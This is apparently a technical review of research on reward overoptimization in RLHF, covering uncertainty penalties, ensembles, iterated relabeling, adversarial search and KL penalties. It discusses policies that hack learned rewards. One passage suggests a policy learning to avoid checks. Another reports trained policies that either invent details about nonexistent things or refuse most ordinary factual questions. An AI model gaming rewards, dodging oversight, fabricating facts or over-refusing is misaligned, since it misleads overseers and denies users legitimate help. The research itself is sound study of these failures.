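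The term under π measures how much the learned reward underrates the competitor's responses. The term under π̂ measures how much it overrates the trained policy's responses, which is hard to bound because that policy was selected for its high learned reward. With high probability, subtracting enough uncertainty from r̂ makes it lower than r*, so the term under π̂ can't be positive. The shortfall then depends only on how well the comparisons cover the competitor's responses.

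Developers can also build this pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does so by fine-tuning and reports results comparable to or better than those of several existing methods on movie reviews and Reddit summaries. It tested relatively small models and only fixed sets of comparisons.

When new labels are available, Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy maximizes the estimated reward minus the usual KL penalty. The other, an "enhancer", favors responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the main policy's. β times the KL divergence between the two policies can't exceed a measure of the information gained. Labelers compare one response from each policy, and the developer keeps the main policy that performs best on a validation set.

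The number of comparisons this requires grows with the square of the number of features, but the guarantee holds even if the initial comparisons don't cover good responses. The main policy gets neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty, because the enhancer's labels are supposed to remove the uncertainty. The theory therefore supports separating exploration from the released policy, but it supports a penalty for uncertainty only when the comparisons are fixed. A developer who explores for a while and stops early is between having fixed comparisons and exploring enough to remove the uncertainty.

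Xiong and colleagues' main language-model experiment combined 25,000 existing comparisons with 52,000 new ones over three rounds. The second response in each new pair came from the starting model, so the experiment doesn't test the enhancer. The resulting policy had an average gold reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for DPO on about the same number of existing comparisons, which is evidence that fresh labels help. The researchers note that neural networks have no exact formula for the uncertainty the enhancer should maximize, and they suggest substitutes such as best-of-n samples or a different sampling temperature.

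Most methods that use exploration bonuses blur the distinction because they train a single policy. Chen and colleagues point out that the bonus in methods such as XPO makes training overestimate uncertain rewards. For example, the algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, and the next policy is the optimal one for this inflated reward. That policy both supplies responses for comparison and is the product of the training so far. In the worked example, a developer who released it after the first round would give users one of the two untested responses 29% of the time.

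*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO, 2024) uses the same method to either raise or lower reward for uncertainty. Its term for the best achievable value favors high values when the developer can collect new labels and low values when the comparisons are fixed. A developer who wants both an exploring policy and a cautious release would have to train twice. A simpler option is to remove the bonus before the last round, as Xie and colleagues did in their test of XPO.

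Separation isn't possible when users supply the comparisons. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) distinguishes collecting data during training from collecting it after deployment. In training, only the final policy matters, so a developer can show labelers a bad response. After deployment, both responses in a comparison go to a user, and the paper's performance measure counts how far each one falls short.

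### Does disagreement reveal errors?

Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the reward, the method depends on σ being large where the reward model is wrong. Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a way to reduce overoptimization in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often people disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons but with different seeds.

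In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to 75% when some were flipped. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did overoptimize when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

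Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models' accuracy on familiar comparisons was nearly identical, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when scoring sixteen new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different responses more than half the time, on both summarization and general helpfulness.

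Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, best-of-n responses beat the starting model's 90% of the time with a pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates are based on scores from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A separate language model also scored ensembles higher, but its scores showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

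The rule for combining the scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from averaging out the models' separate mistakes, which doesn't require pessimism. Coste and colleagues did find a clear advantage for pessimism when some labels were randomly flipped. But random flips are probably easier to handle than the habits of real labelers, because they don't favor any particular style of answer.

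All members of an ensemble shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, lists made up roughly half of the policy's responses. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, and ensembles helped little.

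Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction. When they do, their scores vary little, so pessimism barely lowers the reward. Optimism wouldn't help either, because a developer who chose comparisons by disagreement would have little reason to send those responses to labelers.

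### Measuring distance from the comparisons

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. With e as the model's representation of a response, the uncertainty is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

M has the same role as H but accumulates the representations of single responses instead of differences, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. U can therefore be large for an unfamiliar response even if several reward models would give it similar scores. The proof that U bounds the error assumes an infinitely wide network.

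They also tested U on responses that a policy produced during reinforcement learning, a test that matters more than accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. A 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true reward, and the policy and reward model each had 7 billion parameters. U generally increased as the gap between the learned and true rewards grew. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well. On Reddit summaries, it didn't rise steadily with the gap, even with five models.

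This is encouraging evidence that U can signal overoptimization. However, both U and the gap grew during training, which may explain part of their relationship. For a penalty to work, U must also distinguish overrated responses from others that the policy gives at the same point in training.

Their training method, AdvPO, uses U less harshly than a separate penalty on every response would. It looks for the single set of last-layer weights within the confidence region that gives the policy the lowest average score relative to a set of reference responses. Suppose two equally common responses lie the same distance from the reference average in opposite, uncertain directions. Any change to the weights that lowers one score relative to that average raises the other by the same amount, so the policy's average doesn't change. Separate penalties would lower both scores, even though no single set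 of weights could lower both relative to the reference average.

People and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, it won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. It also beat a policy trained with the same U as a penalty on each response, by 67% to 30% on summaries and 36% to 24.5% on conversations.

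Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries came from the reference responses. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%, almost the same margin as over PPO. Against a version of PPO that used them, it won by 55% to 39%. Careful handling of uncertainty seems to have helped, but having good responses to compare with may have helped more.

Other comparisons of uncertainty methods found no method that was consistently best. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested a Bayesian head, a method that randomly disables parts of the network, and two kinds of ensemble, all trained on three preference datasets. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but not all, and the choice of starting network mattered more than the method. Larger models gained less than expected, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods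 usually beat random selection at picking out reliable scores, but not consistently across three datasets.

*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to evaluate the uncertainty estimates on their own. Its results therefore don't show whether a σ that is accurate on a standard benchmark stays accurate on responses that training selects for their high scores.

### Pessimism without a reward model

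DPO has no separate reward model to penalize, but an ensemble of policies can take its place. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, divide the comparisons into separate parts and train a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. Their method, PEPO, then generates responses with probability proportional to

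min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x)

apart from an adjustment for each policy π_ℓ. If three policies gave the panicking speaker the advice to admit to being nervous with probabilities of 20%, 15% and 1%, this response would count as 1% before rescaling. One skeptical policy is enough to keep an answer rare.

The guarantee for PEPO depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy one hopes to match. For a single prompt, the measure is

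C = Σ π(y)² / π_data(y)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the compared responses. Suppose this was the reference model in the worked example. Then C is 1 for the reference model itself, about 13 for the policy that gives the good rare response 36% of the time, and 100 for a policy that always gives one rare response. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the largest C of any policy, which is 100 here and would be astronomical for text. PEPO's depends only on the C of the policy being matched, but that still means it needs about 13 times as many comparisons to match the policy with the good rare response as to match the reference model. Pessimism avoids being misled by rare bad responses, but it doesn't make rare good ones easier to find.

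The guarantee applies when every response is a separate option, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of responses. For text, the evidence for PEPO is experimental. On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO leveled off. With each method taken at its best point, PEPO beat its starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO. Two or three policies were enough. Using too many hurt performance on Mistral and Zephyr, both 7-billion-parameter models, because each policy had less data.

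PEPO combines its policies each time it generates a response, so it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues recommend it for the last stage of training, so it suits a released policy better than one that must keep exploring. They leave to future work an optimistic version for collecting new labels.

### Correcting the direction of an update

SignCert-PO, the training method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates how easily the sign of a response's advantage could be wrong. It samples several responses to a prompt, computes each one's advantage A relative to the group, and finds how far the reward model's last-layer weights would have to change to reverse the sign of A. That distance is

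Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the response's representation and h̄ is the group's average. A small Δ means that a slight change to the reward model would turn encouragement into discouragement, or the reverse. The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the change it guards against.

This adjustment raises some uncertain rewards and lowers others. If ε‖h − h̄‖ is 0.3 for four responses, advantages of 0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.5 become 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. Training therefore makes an unusual response less likely if it scores slightly above average and more likely if it scores slightly below. The researchers set ε so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch changes sign, which was 40% in one set of runs.

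They compared the method with a variance penalty, AdvPO, and the approach of Dai and colleagues, which restricts training to tokens that the comparison data supports. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat human-written references according to a gold model. The summary columns use Reddit posts, and the others use a set of general instructions.

| Training method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
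| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No correction | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Dai and colleagues | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

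SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though several of the other methods' results come from a single run. The variance penalty did worse than no correction in all four summarization settings. The penalty was computed from three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, which probably hurt it, but larger ones didn't help with the smallest Pythia model. The researchers also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate. A developer with only a limited set of human labels couldn't tune a correction that well.

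Responses with a larger Δ were more likely to have an advantage whose sign matched the gold model's, so Δ carries information about errors. But it measures how unusual a response is compared with others in its group, not with the labeled data. If a policy has learned to answer every prompt with a list, the lists may have similar representations. The distances would then be small and the correction weak, even if the labeled data contained few lists and the reward model overrated all of them.

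## Can fresh human labels correct the reward model in time?

Fresh labels can expose errors that no uncertainty estimate detects, such as a reward model overrating every answer formatted as a list. In simulations, regular relabeling prevents the worst overoptimization, and small, frequent updates need far fewer labels than collecting them all at once. Some overoptimization remains, though, and the labelers in these experiments were reward models or language models rather than people. If people misjudge unfamiliar answers, the reward model could learn their mistakes, however promptly they label.

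### The cost of a delay

Suppose again that the advice to have a couple of drinks starts at 0.1% of the policy's answers and that its odds grow by about 10% with each update. If a corrected score arrives after 10 updates, the advice already makes up 0.27% of answers. That share is 2% if the score arrives after 30 updates, 13% after 50, and 96% after 100.

A long delay also makes the next labels less useful. When half of the answers give the bad advice, half of all random pairs contain one answer that gives it and one that doesn't. When 96% of the answers give it, only about 8% of pairs are mixed this way, and in nearly all the others labelers choose between two versions of the same bad advice.

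Correcting the reward model doesn't immediately correct the policy. If the odds of the advice fell as fast as they had risen, getting from 96% back to 0.1% would take another 100 updates. The developer can avoid this by retraining the starting model against the corrected scores.

### Four rounds of relabeling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated rounds of labeling and training remove overoptimization or only postpone it. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, ran PPO for 6,000 steps and measured the gold score on 2,000 other instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

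In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar divergences however the researchers combined the comparisons.

They tried three ways of using the comparisons from each round: pooling them all, keeping only the latest 1,000, and drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

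Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, and more data reduces overoptimization whatever its source. But the runs that kept only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, without the extra data. So comparisons from a recent policy seem to help. Wolf and colleagues didn't test the natural alternative of spending all 4,000 labels on the starting model's responses. Their first round may also have been easy to beat, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely did better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

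Combining the reward models helped less than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the latest model alone. This may be because the older models have to extrapolate to the newer responses, so averaging dilutes the latest model's corrections. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest of their scores worked better, and by the fourth round both methods did nearly as well as pooling the data.

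Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. After so much training, the policy's outputs varied too little for reinforcement learning to find better ones. As a compromise, they started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. This steadily improved the average score, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

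Restarting undoes some of the progress made through exploration. If the policy has learned to give a good answer that was once rare, a restart makes the answer rare again. The pooled comparisons still contain labelers' judgments of it, but the new policy has to sample the answer before reinforcement learning can make it more likely.

Gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth. Average scores showed only part of the problem, since Wolf and colleagues found that the full distributions of learned and gold scores moved apart at high KL divergence in every round.

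More rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to finish correcting the reward model. A reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produced would leave it unchanged. Existing proofs that repeated retraining reaches a stable model require that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates this condition. With β = 0.1, raising a response's score by 0.01 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by 1.1. With β = 0.0001, the value in these experiments, it multiplies them by about 10⁴³. Six thousand steps of PPO don't get close to the optimal policy, but they move toward it.

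### Updating after every 64 comparisons

Asghari and colleagues shorten the delay to one batch of 64 comparisons. They also choose which two of the sixteen responses from their 9-billion-parameter policy to compare. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts the labeler's preference for each of the 120 possible pairs. They then send the pair whose predictions vary most to the simulated labeler.

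Each member of the ensemble is the sum of a fixed random network and a trained one. On responses similar to those in past comparisons, the trained networks learn to offset the random ones, so the predictions agree. The random networks still make the predictions differ on other responses.

Labeling the pairs with the most variable predictions avoids wasting labels on differences in wording. One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. Predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the second pair records a preference about the content of the answer.

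However, the policy still generates the candidates, so a response can be labeled only if the policy produces it. If the developer picked two of the sixteen responses at random, each would have a one-in-eight chance of being labeled, so choosing by disagreement can raise that chance at most eightfold. Collecting 20,000 labels involves about 320,000 responses, so a one-in-a-million kind of response will probably never appear. The 100 networks also share one underlying language model, so they may all score a response wrongly in the same way.

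For two responses y and y′, let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that the labeler prefers y. The policy update for y is

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y|x)

apart from a penalty for moving away from a running average of recent policies. Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the policy's parameters that most increases the log-probability of y. Without ε, a p of 0.7 would push y up with a strength of 0.2 and y′ down with the same strength.

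Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an "affirmative nudge". With ε = 0.01, for example, the two pushes become 0.21 upward and 0.19 downward. They added the nudge because earlier online methods improved for a while before their win rates collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate limits the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

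Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change stabilizes training, but the way they sample may be the reason. Lowering the probability of a bad response raises that of others, which aren't necessarily better. Because the policy samples each token from the five most probable, adding the same ε to every update would, on average, move probability toward those five tokens and away from all the rest. It would have no effect on average if the policy sampled from its full distribution. If this explanation is right, the change also makes the rarest responses even less likely.

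With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues credit both the online updates and the choice of informative pairs. Extrapolating from fitted curves, they also project a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, with one million matching the performance of one billion used offline. They had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times as many labels as they had.

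Each policy update still uses about 192 unlabeled pairs alongside the 64 labeled ones, so the method depends on the reward model generalizing correctly from the labeled pairs to the unlabeled ones.

### Frequent checks or severe ones

The comparison between online and offline training changes several things at once. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied the frequency of checks more directly, although their checks corrected the policy's reward and left the reward model as it was. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 600 updates and used the average of two larger gold models as the true reward. For a random share of responses, the policy received

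gold score − F · max(0, learned score − gold score − τ)

instead of the learned score. The policy thus paid a fine F for each point by which the reward model overrated a response, beyond a tolerance τ. The researchers kept the share of checked responses times F equal to 1, so that rarer checks carried heavier fines. Two language models from an unrelated family then compared the final policy's answers with the starting model's.

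| Responses checked | Fine F | Win rate over the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | None | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% planned, 8.2% in practice, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |

Rare, severe checks barely changed the win rate, but they looked effective by the gold models' own scores. The share of the learned-score gain that the gold score did not match fell from 41% to 20%. The gold models had also provided the labels, so their scores were not an independent test, and the discrepancy was found by using a separate judge to measure the win rate.

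Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training. When fines are rare but huge, a few responses dominate an update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with checks on 2% of responses and −7.5 with checks on 20%. More frequent checks also give the policy more gold scores to learn from. Checking 5% without a fine raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, which suggests the fines mattered more, but the researchers didn't run this control at 20%.

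The targeted checks, which went to responses that one reward model scored much higher than another, were about as efficient per check as random ones. Their cost rose during training because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, possibly because the policy was learning to avoid checks. The evidence for this is weak, since the confidence interval for the difference from random checks includes zero. Choosing pairs for labeling by disagreement gives the policy a reason to avoid being chosen only if it also loses reward when chosen.

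A 20% rate means about 61,000 checks over the 600 updates, which is easy for a gold model but a large job for people. A 2% rate would still require about 6,100.

Developers also need to know how long a correction keeps working. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed how much a reward model rewarded headers, lists and closing summaries. Before training, they scored policy samples with the original and edited reward models. They then calculated the covariance, among responses to the same prompt, between the change in score and how much the original model overrated the response. If an edit lowers the scores of the most overrated responses, this covariance is negative and overrating should decline.

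Over the first 30 updates, this calculation ranked the edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By update 200, the ranking had reversed. Three genuine upgrades to the reward model kept their order, so a correction doesn't always become outdated this quickly. But a repair that looks better in a short trial can do worse later, after the policy has shifted to other features.

### Fixing one error while another grows

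Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining on a policy's exploitative responses can reinforce the errors it exploits. The responses that a policy gives now determine what the reward model learns next, and therefore which responses will score well later. Ordinary RLHF trains the policy as if the reward model were fixed. A policy that took the later changes into account would instead maximize

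r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The second part is the steering term. I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if this response had slightly more weight in the model's training data. The vector ḡ is the change in parameters that would most raise the average score of the policy's responses. Their inner product is positive if training the reward model on this response would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them.

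Computing this term exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If labelers gave numerical ratings u, the correction would be

−γ · (r − u) · ‖∇r‖²

where γ sets its strength and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily the score moves when the reward model's parameters change. The reward model overrates the advice about drinks by three points. If γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5, the advice loses 1.5 points and drops from one point above the usual answers to half a point below them. An underrated answer gains reward in the same way, so the correction could also help a good rare response.

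The difficulty is that the reward model is supposed to predict u, so Gauthier and colleagues also test a version that infers the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update reduced a response's lead over another, this version assumes the lead is still too large and lowers the response's reward.

In their toy experiments, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model, a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained on exact ratings of the last 50 samples. The policy first moved toward the best point and then drifted away. This collapse largely disappeared with 256 units per layer. Keeping every past sample also let the policy approach the best point, but increasing the memory from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help.

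Given these results, "reinforcing errors" is a misleading description, at least when labels are accurate. Each rating in the toy experiment was exact, so training on an overrated point lowered its score. But a small network with a short memory can correct its scores in one region while its scores elsewhere remain wrong or get worse, and the policy moves there. Gauthier and colleagues describe the same process informally. This explanation is also consistent with the four-round experiment, in which pooling all past comparisons worked best.

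They then tested the correction on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short candidate responses and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. The reward model learned from a comparison between that candidate and a reference response. A separate language model judged the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

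| Version of the correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the simulated labeler's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Infers the error from reward-model updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% win rate is not a fair measure of foresight, because the method computed its correction by consulting the simulated labeler about all eight candidates for each prompt, while standard training received only one comparison per prompt. A simpler method with the same access, such as training on whichever candidate the labeler preferred, might have done as well. The 54.6% version had no extra access, but its advantage is small and comes from one training run.

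Another problem is the labeler, which was a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from. It labeled a response as better if it assigned that response a higher average log-probability per token, so its labels favored answers that the starting model would probably have given anyway. The correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which would help avoid overoptimization but make it harder to find better answers that are rare.

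### Refreshing the reward model without labels

Labels are expensive, so a reward model that could keep up with the policy without them would be useful. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their model, R2M, takes the policy's internal representation of each response as an extra input. After each step, the method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as the winner and loser of a comparison and trains part of the reward model on them. An additional term spreads the scores further apart.

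With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.5%, compared with 28.4% when the reward model stayed fixed. The reward model's accuracy on separate preference data rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, so it seems to have gained useful information from the policy. Retraining only the reward model's scoring layer, without the policy's representations, raised the win rate from 28.4% to 31.0%.

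But the method can't directly detect that the highest-scoring response is bad. If the reward model gives its top score to the advice about drinks, the next update trains it to widen the gap between that advice and the lowest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues recompute the scores before the update, so the policy's representations might change the ranking. If they don't, someone who disagrees with the score has to correct it.

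### Searching for failures in advance

A developer can also look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy exploits them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, finds both good answers that score low and bad answers that score high.

To find underrated answers, REFORM starts with a policy trained on human preferences. At each position, it considers only the policy's most probable tokens and favors those that lead to a low score. The answer should still be good because a well-trained policy might produce each of these tokens. To find overrated answers, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers it toward high scores. REFORM keeps a new answer only if the reward model misranks it against the other response in the original comparison. It then adds the corrected comparison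 to the training data.

The search for underrated answers is valuable because ordinary relabeling seldom finds them.

REFORM added about 10% to the training data. The retrained reward models were generally more accurate than ordinary ones on answers with padding, repeated phrases or misspelled words, but slightly less accurate on those with capitalized words. On unaltered comparisons, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The test covered only these four known alterations, so it doesn't show whether the retrained models would resist other failures a policy might find.

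REFORM assigns labels based on how it generated the answers. If steering toward low scores makes the good policy write a bad answer, REFORM still labels that answer as good, which teaches the reward model a new mistake. GPT-4 and Gemini checked whether the answers were of the intended kind, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label them in practice.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* takes a similar shortcut with the overrated responses its trained adversary finds. It adds about 1,000 of them to the comparisons, always as the response rejected in favor of an ordinary one. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find failures. RLHF with the new reward model then ran for three times as many steps before it showed signs of reward hacking.

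This stability could reduce exploration. When its two reward models disagree sharply, the method treats the lower score as correct. This was usually reasonable in the simulated setting, where disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the adversary's responses, compared with −0.05 among ordinary responses. But suppose the advice to admit to being nervous is good, and only one reward model scores it highly. The method would add the advice as a rejected response, and both the search and the retraining would make the policy less likely to give it.

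### What people can and cannot correct

A person who read the advice could prevent that mistake, and some evidence suggests that people can recognize a reward model's failures. The same adversary attacked three leading reward models, and human judges and two large language models assessed the results. More than 80% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the reward model scored the worse response higher. But many of these failures were crude, such as answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle, so they provide little evidence about whether people notice a plausible but wrong answer.

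Invented facts are a harder test. In the rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 things that do not exist, including studies, laws and novels. The starting models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Training against one reward model raised these rates to 97% and 100%. Training against the other lowered them to 17% and 30%, but those policies also declined to answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions. Neither reward model could check facts. The first gave higher scores to confident details, and the second to answers that explained how to look something up.

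A hurried labeler can't check facts either. Suppose labelers always prefer the honest answer when they look up the study, but choose the confident made-up answer 70% of the time when they don't. Most labels will then favor the honest answer only if labelers look up the study in more than 29% of comparisons. Below that rate, the developer would do better to buy fewer labels and pay for more checking.

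Ordinary disagreement is less dangerous because it mostly slows the correction. The simulations make correction easier than it would be with people. Gauthier and colleagues train the reward model on the labeler's exact preference probability, which is like averaging the votes of an unlimited number of people. Asghari and colleagues draw a random choice for each pair, but the randomness doesn't favor any particular kind of answer beyond the simulated labeler's preferences.

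When labelers share a mistaken preference, the policy learns it sooner with frequent updates. The steering correction wouldn't help, since it measures the reward model's error against the labelers' judgments. Choosing informative pairs could make the problem worse, because the reward model would learn the mistake from fewer comparisons.

Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI responses grow more complex. They suggest that an AI could help by framing the comparison, for instance by giving a reason to prefer one response, which a person then checks. If the policy cited an invented study, the AI could point out that the study doesn't appear in the cited journal, and a person could confirm this in a minute. But a persuasive false reason could mislead the labeler, and their experiments did not test this kind of help.

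## How much protection does a KL penalty give, and what does it cost exploration?

A KL penalty reduces the training objective when the model makes a response much more likely than the reference model does, so it limits good rare answers as well as overrated ones. When the penalty is strong, exploration therefore has little to gain. Weakening it enough for rare answers to dominate the model's output also leaves much less protection if their scores are wrong.

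### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that online RLHF can learn efficiently without an exploration bonus or pessimism. In each round, the method fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the optimal policy for it under a KL penalty. A labeler then compares one response from this policy with one from the reference model. The method is "greedy" because it uses the estimated rewards without correcting for uncertainty.

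Regret is the total, over T rounds, of how far each round's policy falls short of the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective. The regret of greedy sampling grows only as log T. Without a KL penalty, no method can guarantee slower growth than √T in general.

The proof relies on a limit to how far the policy can move. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, where exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is an average of such factors, so it lies in the same range, and therefore

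exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would always give the top-scoring response, and a mistaken reward estimate could stop it from ever trying a better one. With the penalty, the policy still gives every response sometimes, whatever the reward model has learned, and the reference model's samples provide some information about any response the policy might come to favor.

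The KL penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the reward estimate. The objective is almost flat near the optimal policy, so the loss from a wrong estimate is at most 1/β times the average squared error. If the error shrinks as 1/√t, its square shrinks as 1/t, which sums to about log T over T rounds. Without a penalty, the loss is proportional to the error itself, and 1/√t sums to about 2√T.

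### What happens when β is small

For a fixed β, the bound grows logarithmically with T, but it also contains a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks. This factor appears because the proof uses the ratio limit to convert accuracy on the reference model's responses into accuracy on the policy's. Wu and colleagues state the factor as exp(1/β), but their detailed proof gives exp(2/β) for Bradley-Terry preferences and up to exp(9/β) for preferences that don't come from a single reward.

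At β = 0.1, the constants in the Bradley-Terry bound already multiply to about 5 × 10¹⁰. The loss in any round is at most 2 points, so the bound is uninformative until labelers have made tens of billions of comparisons.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The two-response example that Xie and colleagues used against online DPO suggests that some such factor is. Greedy sampling can get stuck on that example just as online DPO can, because the reference model also rarely gives the better response. The two results are compatible because passive exploration is efficient when β is large but can fail when β is small.

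The last column shows where the change happens. It gives the amount that finding the earlier one-in-a-million answer, which scores one point above the usual ones, would add to the penalized objective if the extra point is real.

| β | Limit on the probability ratio, exp(1/β) | Unusual answer's share at the optimum | Value of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 370,000 | 0.000002 |
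| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.31 |
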